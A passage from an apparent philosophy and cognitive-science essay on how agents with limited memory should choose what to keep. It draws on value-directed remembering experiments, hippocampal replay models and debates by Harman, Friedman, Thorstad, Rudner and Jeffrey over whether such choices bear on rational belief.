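Agents might also end up with similar models because of how the world is arranged. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, a subject of episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022), is that most details of a system don't affect anything far away, and that a few summaries capture nearly all the details that do. A wide range of agents should then learn the same summaries. For example, almost anyone who wants to predict how a container of gas will affect its surroundings can use its temperature, pressure and volume instead of tracking each molecule.

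The hypothesis has not been proven in general. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved that, under certain conditions, one agent can translate its summaries into another's, but they assumed that both agents already make the same predictions about their environment. Agents with too little memory may not reach that agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks trained in different ways are representing data more and more similarly. This convergence fits the hypothesis, but similar training data could also explain it.

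If the hypothesis is true, values have less influence on which concepts an agent uses, but they can still influence which facts it stores. The guard robot and the plant robot could both have the concepts of a door and a plant, while the guard robot keeps track of the doors and the plant robot keeps track of the plants.

### Many goals and too little memory

These results describe what an agent needs in order to do well at every goal in some set. If its memory is too small to meet those needs, it must do worse at some of the goals. Richens and colleagues accept a version of this point when they write that the accuracy of an agent's model limits its capabilities. Their theorem doesn't determine which capabilities an agent should give up.

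Suppose an agent will face one of three goals, C, D or E, but has only one bit of memory for the pair. The table shows its chance of success at each goal, and its average chance when all three goals are equally likely and when D is three times as likely as each of the others.

| What the bit records | C | D | E | Average, equal chances | Average, D more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.5 | **1** | 0.75 | 0.65 |
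| Whether both are 1 | **1** | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| Whether they are equal | 0.75 | **1** | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.85** |

None of the seven ways to use the bit is best for all three goals. If the goals are equally likely, the agent should record whether both bits are 1, but if D is more likely, it should record whether they are equal. It could learn how often each goal arises by keeping count, which would be value-free. But it should also record whether the bits are equal if the goals are equally likely and success at D is worth three times as much, and it could not learn what success is worth by counting how often D arises.

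The agent could avoid estimating these chances by choosing the memory that minimizes its largest expected loss at any goal. If success at each of the three goals is worth 1, recording whether both bits are 1 keeps this loss to 0.25, and no other one-bit record does better. If success at D is worth 3 instead, the same record has an expected loss of 0.75 at D, so the agent should record whether the bits are equal, which limits the largest loss to 0.5. The agent can follow this rule without knowing how likely each goal is, but it still needs to know what each goal is worth.

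Even an agent with very flexible goals will not have every possible goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers agents meant for many environments and tasks, but still holds that a model need only capture properties relevant to its purpose. A household robot that might receive any instruction about its building should keep a broad and mostly accurate model of the building, which it can do without predicting the instructions. It has no comparable reason to store the positions of distant galaxies, even if it is much less certain about them than about the building.

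## Do people and trained agents keep what matters to them?

The results so far concern what a limited agent ought to keep. Some psychology experiments test whether the selection claim also describes what people do keep. A useful test has to separate how likely a person is to need a memory from how much difference having it will make if they do. An agent can estimate the likelihood by counting, but the size of the difference depends on its values.

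### How likely a person is to need a memory

In 1989 John Anderson and Robert Milson proposed analysing human memory as an efficient search through a huge store. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, state the rule for ending the search. Let $p$ be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, $G$ the gain from retrieving it and $C$ the cost of considering it. The search goes through memories in order of $p$, from the highest down, and should stop when

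$$C > pG.$$

An agent's values affect the rule's result through $G$. Suppose considering a memory lowers a robot's utility by 0.05, and there is a 1% chance that the robot needs to know tonight whether the back door's lock is broken. If knowing would spare the guard robot a loss of 10, $pG$ is 0.1, which is more than 0.05, so the search should continue. If it would spare the plant robot a loss of only 2, $pG$ is 0.02 and the search should stop.

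The rule uses the gain only to decide when to stop. If some memories are worth more than others, the gain should also affect the order in which the agent searches them. For example, a memory of a gas leak with a need probability of 0.01 and a gain of 100 should come before a memory of the hallway tiles with a need probability of 0.2 and a gain of 1.

Anderson and Schooler tested only the part of the theory about need. They could not record every demand on people's memories, so they analysed three substitutes: the words in 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, the words adults said to children, and the senders of the e-mails Anderson received over almost five years. They counted how often each word or sender had appeared in the previous 100 days (or 100 utterances) and checked whether it appeared in the next day (or utterance).

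In the headlines, a word's chance of appearing was almost equal to the proportion of past days on which it had appeared. The chance was 76% of that proportion for speech to children and 90% for e-mail. In all three records, each doubling of the time since the last appearance reduced the odds of a reappearance by 40% to 44%.

Human forgetting follows a curve of the same type. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Each doubling of the delay reduced the saving by about 8%. His results match the theory only in the shape of the curve, but the theory doesn't predict its steepness, so the difference between 8% and 40% doesn't refute it.

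The records also match the way spacing affects memory. People who study something twice in close succession recall it better soon afterwards, but worse after a long delay, than people who space the two sessions far apart. Similarly, a word that appeared twice in quick succession was more likely to return soon, but less likely to return much later, than a word whose two appearances were far apart. A burst of appearances long ago probably concerned a passing event. Researchers have since found similar patterns in tweets and Reddit comments.

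Anderson and Schooler think that memory has this form because the environment does, though they allow that the match could be a coincidence. Even if they are right, the match doesn't show that values play a role. A headline about a war and one about a hat each count as one demand on memory, and none of the three records includes how much a person gained by remembering. A person's aims may affect what they need to remember, since Anderson's work presumably influenced who wrote to him, but the study doesn't measure this. We would expect the same results from a rule that ignores values and keeps whatever came up often and recently.

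### Words worth different numbers of points

An experimenter can test for an effect of value by varying the gain while keeping need constant. *Prioritizing meaning* gives the example of a patient, who has more reason to remember the name of a newly prescribed drug than the name of the receptionist. In the laboratory, psychologists use a task called value-directed remembering, in which people study items worth different numbers of points and try to earn the highest total by recalling them.

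*The effects of aging on selectivity and control in short-term recall* (Castel, Benjamin and colleagues, 2002) reports four such experiments, each with 16 to 24 students and the same number of older adults, whose average age was about 70. In the first three, participants saw lists of 12 words, usually for one second per word. Each word in a list was worth a different number of points, from 1 to 12. Participants then had 20 seconds to recall what they could.

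In the third experiment, people saw some lists without points. The table compares how many words they recalled from those lists with how many they recalled when trying to maximise their score. For the lists without points, the rows are based on values that the experimenters assigned to the words but did not show to participants.

| Points for the word | Students, no points shown | Students, maximising score | Older adults, no points shown | Older adults, maximising score |
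|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 36% | 9% | 30% | 4% |
| 4–9 | 38% | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| 10–12 | 42% | 74% | 36% | 78% |

Students recalled 8% fewer words when maximising their score, but judging by their recall rates, those words were worth about 39 points per list instead of 31. They gained points by giving up low-value words for high-value ones, much as agent A gives up Y to keep X.

Castel and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index,

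$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance score}}{\text{ideal score} - \text{chance score}}.$$

Someone who recalls the words worth 12, 10, 9 and 8 points scores 39. The four most valuable words would have scored 42, and four random words would score 26 on average, so the index is (39 − 26)/(42 − 26) = 13/16, or about 0.81. The index was 0.66 for students and 0.76 for older adults when they tried to maximise their scores, and close to zero when the experimenters told them to ignore the points.

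The second experiment tested whether people had simply not read the low-value words. Each word's value appeared only after the word had disappeared, and students still recalled 75% of the 12-point words and 18% of the 1-point words. People might also have repeated two or three high-value words to themselves until the end of the list, so in the fourth experiment they did a minute of arithmetic before recalling a list of 20 words. Students then recalled 71% of the words worth 19 or 20 points and 36% of those worth 1 or 2, while older adults recalled 44% and 10%. Holding a few words in mind cannot explain all of the difference between high-value and low-value words. It probably does explain why the older adults had been more selective than the students, since they were no longer more selective after the arithmetic.

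The result has held up in other versions of the task. In *The effect of value on long-term associative memory*, the advantage of high-value items lasted from five minutes to 24 hours. The review *Value-Directed Remembering* reports that the effect is strong when people must recall items unaided, but tends to be weaker when they must recognise them. This difference could mean that value affects how easily people retrieve a memory as well as whether they have it.

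#### When there is room for everything

In the two-bit example, payoffs stopped affecting what the agents kept once they had room for both bits. *Strategy effects and value directed recall of sub- and supra-span word lists* (Babu, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of whether the same is true of people. The researchers gave students lists of 3, 6, 9 or 12 words, again worth 1 to 12 points each. Three words are within most people's short-term memory capacity.

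In one experiment, 44 students knew the length of each list in advance. They recalled three-word lists almost perfectly, with no detectable effect of value, but recalled high-value words better than low-value ones in all the longer lists. In another experiment, 46 students did not know the lengths in advance, and they recalled high-value words better even in three-word lists. Across the two experiments, knowing the length in advance improved recall of low-value words but made no clear difference to recall of high-value ones.

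This pattern fits the selection claim well. Students who don't know whether a list will exceed their capacity have a reason to neglect low-value words from the start, and on short lists they will sometimes neglect words they could have remembered. However, recall of the three-word lists was nearly perfect, so any effect of value would be hard to see there. The students also had little financial reason to be selective, because they earned a $5 bonus for reaching 250 points out of a possible 2,340. They may have been following the instructions or enjoying the game. Either way, they had a goal that made some words worth more than others, but the experimenters had just given them that goal.

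In these tasks participants may recall as many items as they can, but a stricter design tests only one. *Getting value out of working memory through strategic prioritisation* describes experiments in which people saw a short sequence of coloured shapes, one worth four points and the others one point each. Every shape was equally likely to be tested, so the points did not help people predict which one they would need to remember. Babu and colleagues report that studies that reward one item more highly generally find that people remember that item better.

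People may not be choosing deliberately in all these cases. Babu and colleagues interpret the short-list results as evidence of strategy, since an automatic effect should have appeared whether or not students knew the length of the list. But they also describe an experiment by Hennessee and colleagues in which the effect persisted after participants learned that the valuable items no longer mattered. Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2024) suggest that strategic and automatic effects of value may depend on different mechanisms. The selection claim is compatible with both kinds of effect, because a rule can select memories without the agent deliberately applying it.

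#### High stakes and weaker memories

Higher stakes do not always improve memory. In *Shared effects of one's own and others' experiences during reinforcement learning*, participants saw how many points they could win, then saw an image that indicated their chance of winning, and then decided whether to gamble. A loss would take away 10 points. Participants remembered the images less well when the prize was 1 or 100 points than when it was 10.

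The proposed explanation is that when the prize was very high or very low, participants had often decided before the image appeared. If passing earns nothing, a gamble for 100 points is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above 9%, and a gamble for 1 point only when the chance is above 91%. With a prize of 10 the threshold is 50%, so the image is much more likely to affect the choice. Participants gambled on about three quarters of the trials with a prize of 100, half of those with a prize of 10 and a quarter of those with a prize of 1.

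If this explanation is right, the result counts against the idea that people remember whatever accompanies high stakes, but not against the selection claim. The guard robot likewise had no more reason to compute whether the door was unlocked when it stood to lose 1,000 to burglars. But the study was not designed to test this explanation, and people may have remembered the images less well for another reason.

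### Obstacles in a maze

Planning also requires people to choose what to represent. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that a person planning a route through a maze represents only some of its obstacles. If $c$ is a simplified version of the maze and $\pi_c$ is the plan that someone would make with it, then the value of using $c$ is

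$$U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real maze and $C(c)$ increases with the number of obstacles in $c$. Suppose representing an obstacle costs as much as one extra step. A wall that would force a four-step detour on anyone who overlooked it is worth representing. A wall in a corner that no sensible route approaches is not. Moving the goal to that corner could reverse this, although the maze would be the same.

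Participants moved a marker through mazes on a screen and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Other versions of the experiment tested memory for where the obstacles were. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles the model includes, and remembered them better.

Ho and colleagues designed some mazes with an important obstacle far from the best route, to test the simpler explanation that people notice whatever is close to their path. Their model still helped to predict people's responses. But in 2025 Jason da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reported, also from maze experiments, that spatial proximity affects which parts of a maze people have available for planning, and that people simplify more successfully when the relevant parts lie together on one side. So what people represent depends on their goal, but also on habits of visual attention that don't fully adapt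 to that goal.

### Which memories to replay

When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, often fire in sequences that correspond to paths it has taken or might take. Neuroscientists call this replay. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (2018) that the brain selects the memory whose replay would most improve future choices. They calculated the benefit of replaying a memory of a place as

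$$\text{gain} \times \text{need}.$$

Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit the place, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the improvement in expected reward at each visit:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_a \big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(a).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities that the animal chooses action $a$ before and after the replay, and $Q_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the reward it expects from $a$ after the replay.

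For example, suppose a rat turns left or right equally often at a junction. Replaying a memory would teach it that left is worth 10 and right is worth 0, and it would then turn left 90% of the time. The gain is $(0.9 - 0.5) \times 10 = 4$. If the rat expects to visit this junction 0.5 times, the replay is worth $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The rat expects to visit another junction 50 times but already makes the best choice there, so replay has no gain and is worth nothing, despite the much greater need.

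This resembles Anderson and Milson's $pG$, but here the gain differs between memories and so affects which one comes first. Mattar and Daw simulated an agent that used this rule on a track and in a maze. Like rats in earlier experiments, the agent replayed paths forwards before setting off and backwards after receiving a reward, with more backward replay when the reward was larger.

Many of these findings were known before the model, so they test it less severely than new predictions would. In 2019 Alyssa Carey and colleagues recorded brain activity in rats that could run to food or water and were hungry on some days and thirsty on others. Replay favoured the path to the reward that the rats currently wanted less, which is a problem for the simple view that animals replay what they value most. Because the model multiplies gain by need, it allows an animal to neglect a valuable path if it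 has little left to learn about it. Whether the model can explain this result depends on what the rats still had to learn about the path to the less wanted reward.

The model also doesn't explain how a brain could find the best memory to replay. To calculate the gain from a replay, the brain would have to know how the replay would change the animal's choices, which leads back to the regress about deciding what to think about. An animal would need an estimate that takes less computation.

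### Memories that a program learns to discard

An artificial agent can learn which memories to keep if it receives rewards for using them well. Agent A, for instance, could start without knowing what either bit, X or Y, is worth. By storing X on some days and Y on others, it would find that storing X earns it 4.5 more on average.

Moonsu Han and colleagues trained a program to do something similar in *Episodic Memory Reader* (2019). The program processes a long text or video piece by piece before it receives a question about it. Its memory has a fixed number of entries, so when the memory is full, a new entry must replace an old one. The program learns which entry to replace by reinforcement learning, with a reward for answering the later question correctly. On artificial stories, a large collection of trivia questions and questions about television clips, it answered more accurately than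 versions with fixed rules, such as always discarding the oldest entry.

The experiment shows that a learned rule can do better than a fixed one with the same amount of memory. But every correct answer earned the same reward, so the program may have learned only which facts it was likely to need for the questions, and need is what Anderson and Schooler measured. To test for an effect of value, researchers could train two copies of the program on the same material and questions, reward one more for correct answers about people and the other more for correct answers about dates, and compare what they keep.

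Some simulations do vary the reward, but they limit something other than memory. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023), an agent chooses among three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but does not know these values for certain. The simulation penalizes the agent for each bit of information that passes from its beliefs to its choice. As the penalty rises, the agent first stops choosing the worst action and then the middle one, leaving only the best.

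When the penalty for using information is very high, the agent chooses at random. This is not optimal, because always choosing the action with the highest expected reward also uses no information and earns 1 on average instead of 0. The random choices probably arise because the program starts from equal probabilities and stops calculating after a fixed number of rounds. The agent favours valuable actions because its designers programmed it to maximise reward minus the information penalty. The simulation therefore illustrates the effects of that objective but is not independent evidence that agents adopt it.

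### From what people do to what they should do

The evidence that values affect selection is strongest for people who know what each item is worth and cannot remember everything. Even they select imperfectly, since Castel's students reached a selectivity index of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The experiments also barely test the updating claim. The points affected whether participants remembered a 12-point word or a 1-point word, but did not change how they interpreted any evidence.

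Even if people do select what to remember by value, it doesn't follow that they should. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list many apparent errors in human judgement, such as overestimating how often extreme events occur. We wouldn't normally infer that these tendencies are rational from how common they are, and the same caution applies to memory.

Rational analysis cannot close this gap by itself, because it generally starts by assuming that evolution and learning have adapted the mind to its environment. A successful prediction supports the assumptions about the goal, the environment and the effort of thinking only as a whole. Lieder and Griffiths note that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Someone might remember high-value words because their memory balances the benefit of storing each word against the effort, or because large numbers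 excite them and excitement strengthens memory. Both mechanisms would produce the same recall scores here, but the second could fail badly where the most exciting information is not the most useful.

The experiments also measure success in points. By that standard, a student who forgets the words worth few points is using a limited memory well. Someone who thinks that only evidence can make a belief rational can accept this and every result above but still deny that using memory well makes the student's beliefs more rational.

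## Is a rule about what to keep a rule of rational belief?

Evidentialism is a common standard for rational belief. As Thorstad formulates it in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a belief is rational if and only if the agent's total evidence supports it and the agent holds it because of that evidence. This standard applies to beliefs the agent already has and leaves open which of the many well-supported beliefs the agent should have. An evidentialist can therefore accept the selection claim as good advice about using a small memory. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule for selecting beliefs can also make it wrong to believe something that the evidence supports.

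### Harman's principle

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman argued that people need not believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Otherwise, someone who believes that it is raining would also have to believe that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Harman held that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", meaning matters that do not interest one. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011), Harman again argued that people should not waste time and limited resources on inferring endless consequences.

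Harman (1984) applied the principle only to explicit beliefs. A robot that has stored the belief that a hallway has 212 tiles also believes, implicitly, that it has more than 100 tiles and more than 101. These implicit beliefs take up no room, so they are not clutter.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticises a pattern of reasoning in the book, where Harman compares two methods of revising beliefs, finds one too hard, and concludes that the other must be the rational one. But an easy method can still be a bad one. The difficulty of believing every consequence shows at most that nobody has to do it. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, draws a similar comparison with physical limits, since nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand. Because "keep the newest" is also easy to follow, the argument for value-guided selection can't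 rest on difficulty alone. It has to compare how well agents do under the rules they can follow, as the two-bit example does.

### Friedman's prohibition

Harman used his principle to remove a supposed duty to believe. In 2018 the philosopher Jane Friedman turned it into a prohibition. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains her version before arguing against it. The question whether p is true is "junk" for a person at a given time if neither having a belief about it nor knowing the answer would serve any of their interests then. Friedman's rule is that a person must not believe p when the question is junk for them.

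Friedman's rule conflicts with rules that mention only evidence, such as "if your evidence strongly supports p, you may believe p". Suppose a person has strong evidence that the café across the street has an even number of chairs, but the question is junk for them. The evidential rule permits the belief, but Friedman's rule forbids it. Friedman considers two ways to resolve the conflict. If her rule is a test that every genuine rule of belief has to pass, the evidential rule fails, and evidence "can't even, on its own, permit or justify belief". If her rule is just one among others, purely evidential rules can be genuine too, but a person's interests will often override them.

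Here, interests can rule out a well-supported belief, but an interest in p does not permit anyone to believe p without evidence.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues note that moral reasons pose a problem for Friedman's rule. A landlord who doesn't care about his tenants may have no interest in whether their boiler leaks carbon monoxide. Under Friedman's rule, he must not believe that it does, however good his evidence, but he plainly ought to. One could reply that the landlord has an interest in the question even if he doesn't care about it, but then "interest" no longer means what the agent values.

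### The old stove and the neighbour's umbrella

Friedman's rule could apply to having beliefs or to forming them. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reject the first version because of cases like this one. A woman knows that one burner on her stove runs hot, and she still remembers this years later, after moving to a new home with a new stove. The belief now serves none of her interests, but there seems to be nothing wrong with her having it, and we might even admire her memory.

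They argue against the version about forming beliefs by describing someone who has very good evidence that it will rain, and equally good evidence that if it rains, the neighbour will take an umbrella to work. The person has no interest in what the neighbour takes to work, but the question comes up anyway, perhaps because their thoughts wander while they walk the dog. The answer is obvious, so it is hard to see what the person would do wrong by concluding that the neighbour will take an umbrella, yet Friedman's rule forbids that conclusion.

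A defender could say that a person gains an interest in a question just by asking it. The rule would then allow the umbrella belief, but also every other belief about a question that anybody asks, however useless the answer. It would no longer make belief depend on practical interests. The defender could also read the rule as a ban on believing something while having no interest in it. A person could then satisfy it by forming the umbrella belief and becoming interested in the neighbour's umbrella. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that having evidence about umbrellas is no reason to start caring about them.

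Friedman describes a case that is harder for Balcerak Jackson and colleagues. Someone has an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in New York. People are walking in and out of Grand Central Station nearby, and the counter could easily form beliefs about them, but would lose count. Friedman concludes that the counter ought not to form those beliefs. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that the counter should not get distracted, but they think the mistake happens before the counter forms the belief. To conclude that more people are leaving the station than entering it, the counter must first ask the question, look across and compare the two streams of people, and drawing the conclusion after that takes almost no further effort.

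They therefore propose a different rule, that people ought not to ask or consider questions that are junk for them. The rule does not cover how to answer such a question once it has come up, so evidence alone can settle the answer. They also make the rule a recommendation instead of a strict requirement. A professional inquirer who kept asking junk questions would deserve a poor performance review, but perhaps not dismissal.

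In another of their examples, the directions to a hidden sum of money are scattered through a book of bird trivia, and finding them requires reading the whole book. The reader will probably remember some facts about birds, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the reader should not stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

For people, this seems a better account than Friedman's. It also closely matches the selection claim, since values help determine which questions an agent takes up and evidence determines the answers. But it is incomplete as a rule for an agent with a small memory. In the two-bit example, the agent receives X and Y without having asked about either, and has to drop one. The bird reader is in the same position if each fact about geese displaces one of the directions to the money. We also tolerate the belief about the old stove only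 because keeping it is harmless. If a robot with a full memory kept the fact about the burner and lost the location of the gas valve, we would want a rule about what to keep as well as one about what to ask.

### Whether clutter does any harm

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that people are short of storage, as does Michaelian (2010) in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*. He adds that new knowledge can even make room for more, because later facts can be connected to it. A computer's memory has a fixed size, so Harman's concern about storage space may apply to the robot even if it doesn't to its owner.

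Both works treat retrieval as a more serious limit. Michaelian supposes that when a person tries to recall something, their memory has to find the relevant records and then pick out the ones they want. Each accessible record can add to this work. Most forgetting makes a record inaccessible without erasing it, which shortens the search and still allows the person to recover the record later.

Michaelian assesses a memory system by three properties, which he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Reliability is the share of its answers that are true, power is the share of attempts that produce a true answer, and speed is how quickly the answers come. If 100 attempts at recall produce 72 true beliefs, 8 false ones and 20 failures, reliability is 90% and power is 72%. Forgetting 6 of the false beliefs and 2 of the true ones would raise reliability to 97% and lower power only to 70%.

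A memory system cannot directly detect which of its records are false. But many false records are out of date, such as a friend's old telephone number. People tend to use such records less over time, so a system that makes rarely used records inaccessible will lose outdated ones at a higher rate than current ones. It will also lose some true and useful records that are rarely used.

Michaelian argues that a person with a well-organised memory still needs to forget, even if they search only the relevant file, because a single file can grow without limit. Dividing it into ever narrower files makes the person more likely to look in the wrong one, as Cherniak's Smith did with his match.

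Michaelian also describes Jill Price, first known as AJ, who could recall what she had done on every Easter for most of her life. Her memory gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or on intelligence tests, and she spent much of her time recollecting the past. Hers was then the only known case of the condition, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was that she remembered so much or that she could not stop recollecting. The argument about search time doesn't depend on her case.

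His second argument does not depend on the agent having limits. He thinks that if two people have the same interesting beliefs, the one with fewer uninteresting beliefs is in a better epistemic state, because a larger share of that person's beliefs is interesting. This is much less convincing. It implies that an agent with unlimited memory and instant recall would be in a worse epistemic state for knowing the number of chairs in the café, although the knowledge does the agent no harm. It also doesn't help an agent decide whether to give up one interesting belief to get rid of a hundred uninteresting ones. The case for forgetting is stronger when it is based on the time that recall takes.

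Michaelian's view also requires an account of what counts as interesting. A person may be curious about a question now, might be curious if they thought of it, or may have something at stake in the answer without realising it. A memory that keeps information based on past use can track only current curiosity. Michaelian therefore suggests that a good memory need only preserve what the person is curious about. This makes ordinary human forgetting look good, but it lowers the standard. Someone who never thinks about how to shut off the gas still has a great deal at stake in remembering it. Losing this fact because they had never needed it would be a mistake by their own values.

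### Judging the inquiry and the belief separately

Michaelian's standard applies to a whole memory system. It can be good for someone to forget a fact about birds even if they aren't irrational to believe it while they remember it. Thorstad defends a general version of this distinction for inquiry and illustrates it with two cases.

Gertrude, who runs security for a shop, has 17 hours of video of a customer, Bonnie. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence that Bonnie is a shoplifter, but she watches the other 16 hours before reaching that conclusion. Her inquiry wastes time, but the evidence supports her belief.

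In Thorstad's example, Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all suggest that it does, so he stops and concludes that Mainz is larger. However, his total evidence happens to favour Lübeck. Loeb inquired sensibly, since going through everything he knew would have taken too long for such a minor question, but his belief is irrational by the evidentialist standard.

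If a belief were rational exactly when the inquiry behind it was, we would have to change our assessment of both cases, or else give up either evidentialism or the idea that waste counts against an inquiry. Thorstad avoids this by assessing the inquiry and the belief separately. The time an inquiry takes counts against it, and the evidence determines whether the belief is rational.

Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* denies that there are any distinctively epistemic norms of inquiry. People inquire for many reasons and criticise some inquiries as a waste of time, and he thinks we can explain how inquiry works without special norms for it. In a symposium on the book in Syndicate, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. It may be a mistake to investigate a conspiracy theory at all, but someone who does so can still do it well or badly, depending on how they weigh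 counterevidence and choose their sources. Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good as an inquiry, but that this doesn't settle whether anyone ought to carry it out. His norms are about what to do, but he would rather not call them "practical", because they take the value of knowledge and understanding into account along with everything else that matters.

Keeping a record is also an action, and it uses capacity, so the same separation can apply to memory. On this view, Friedman's conclusion doesn't follow, because a belief's uselessness is a reason not to look for it or store it but doesn't affect whether the evidence justifies it.

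Limited memory complicates this separation, because evidentialism makes rational belief depend on the agent's total evidence. Loeb could still have recalled the facts he left out, but an agent that has deleted its evidence cannot, and whether its remaining beliefs are rational is disputed. If its total evidence is whatever it still has, its values have helped determine the evidence by which we judge its beliefs. Agents A and B, for example, saw the same two bits but will rationally have different credences tomorrow. Evidentialists can accept this, but they can no longer say that two agents with the same history should have the same beliefs regardless of what they want.

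Some philosophers would reject the separation. Thorstad (2023) describes two attitudes to ideal rationality, which concerns how an agent should think if it had no cognitive limits. The first treats ideal and bounded rationality as compatible ways to assess the same agent. The second holds that there is only one kind of rationality, which has to allow for limits, just as there is only one kind of rational action. Thorstad leans towards the second. Someone who shares it may find it odd to call Loeb's belief irrational when he could have avoided it only by thinking in an irrationally wasteful way.

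### Values and the acceptance of hypotheses

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about science. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an earlier generation distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. On this view, values could affect the discovery of hypotheses, but only reason and evidence should justify those hypotheses. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for belief, between asking a question and answering it.

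Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical values enter justification too. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough, and the probability required depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

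As with Alice's umbrella, the threshold depends on how bad each possible error is. For the buckles, the two errors might be equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.99. A probability of 0.9 is then enough for the buckles but not for the drug.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that their job is to assign probabilities, which other people can combine with their own values when they act. A scientist often could not choose the right threshold for accepting a hypothesis, because many decisions may depend on it. A 0.995 probability that a vaccine is free of live virus may be high enough for treating cattle but too low for treating children. People can use that probability to make both decisions, but they could not do so with a report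 that the vaccine is "safe".

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.995 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.995. A Bayesian can deny this, because having a credence of 0.995 is different from accepting a claim about that credence, just as being cold is different from accepting a claim about one's temperature. But someone who has to publish the figure must still decide whether the calculation behind it is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her defence allows for forms of report other than plain acceptance, and relies partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

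### Whether Jeffrey's reply needs unlimited resources

Jeffrey's scientist never takes anything uncertain for granted. This takes a lot of computation, because each independent assumption doubles the number of combinations a full calculation has to cover. Taking eight out of ten assumptions as given reduces that number from 1,024 to four.

Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, thinks ordinary belief involves this kind of taking for granted, because on his account believing a claim means being prepared to reason from it when deliberating. He compares beliefs to maps. Drivers in Melbourne used a thick street directory that would have been a poor guide for a hike, and people likewise should take different things as given for different purposes. A reader of history can normally take it as given that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, but should treat the date as merely probable when choosing whether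 to bet on it or on something more certain. His claim is mainly about how people should believe, since a stubborn person could use the same map for everything.

A scientist with limited time also has to take some things for granted, such as that the thermometers work or that a rare effect is too small to matter. It makes sense to check an assumption more carefully if an error would do more harm. Rudner's thresholds then apply to the assumptions behind a probability, even if the scientist never accepts the final hypothesis.

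Limited memory causes a similar problem. The coin-watcher with two memory states can follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting its credence that the coin favours heads, and a user with different stakes can base a decision on that figure. But the best update rule depends on the stakes, so the figures the user can receive depend on the stakes of whoever chose the rule.

#### Climate models

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that Jeffrey's reply fails in climate science. Climate scientists do report probabilities, which they estimate using large computer models. No group has the computing time to simulate everything in detail, so modellers have to set priorities, such as whether to focus on predicting average temperature or rainfall. Each generation of modellers builds on the code of the last. Biddle and Winsberg argue that the probabilities therefore depend on these old priorities,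 which partly reflect what people cared about predicting.

In part, values just affect which subjects an agent investigates. Suppose a modelling group can refine how its model handles either temperature or rainfall in one region. The model will be right 90% of the time on the subject the group refines and 60% of the time on the other. The two possible answers on each subject start out equally likely, and the model predicts strong warming and less rain whichever subject the group refines. The group should report a probability of 0.9 for strong warming and 0.6 for less rain if it refined temperature, and the reverse if it refined rainfall. Its interests affect how much it learns about each subject, but they don't push either probability towards an answer anyone prefers.

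This calculation assumes that the group knows how reliable its model is. Biddle and Winsberg's argument is most serious where modellers don't know this. Forecasts for 2100 have no long track record, so scientists rely partly on agreement between models, but many models share code and assumptions. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time and both predict strong warming, the probability of strong warming rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If one model is in effect a copy of the other, it rises only to 0.8. To choose between these figures, modellers need to know how far the two models share faults. They could find out by rebuilding the models with different priorities and comparing the results, but they lack the computing time to do this for every choice that went into the code.

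With unlimited computing, climate scientists could run every plausible model and weight the results by the evidence, as Solomonoff's theory does with hypotheses. Jeffrey's reply would then work. Scientists with limited resources cannot fully separate their probabilities from past decisions about what was worth modelling. The coin-watcher can know its own update rule and correct for it, but the priorities in a climate model come from many people over decades, and nobody has a full record of them.

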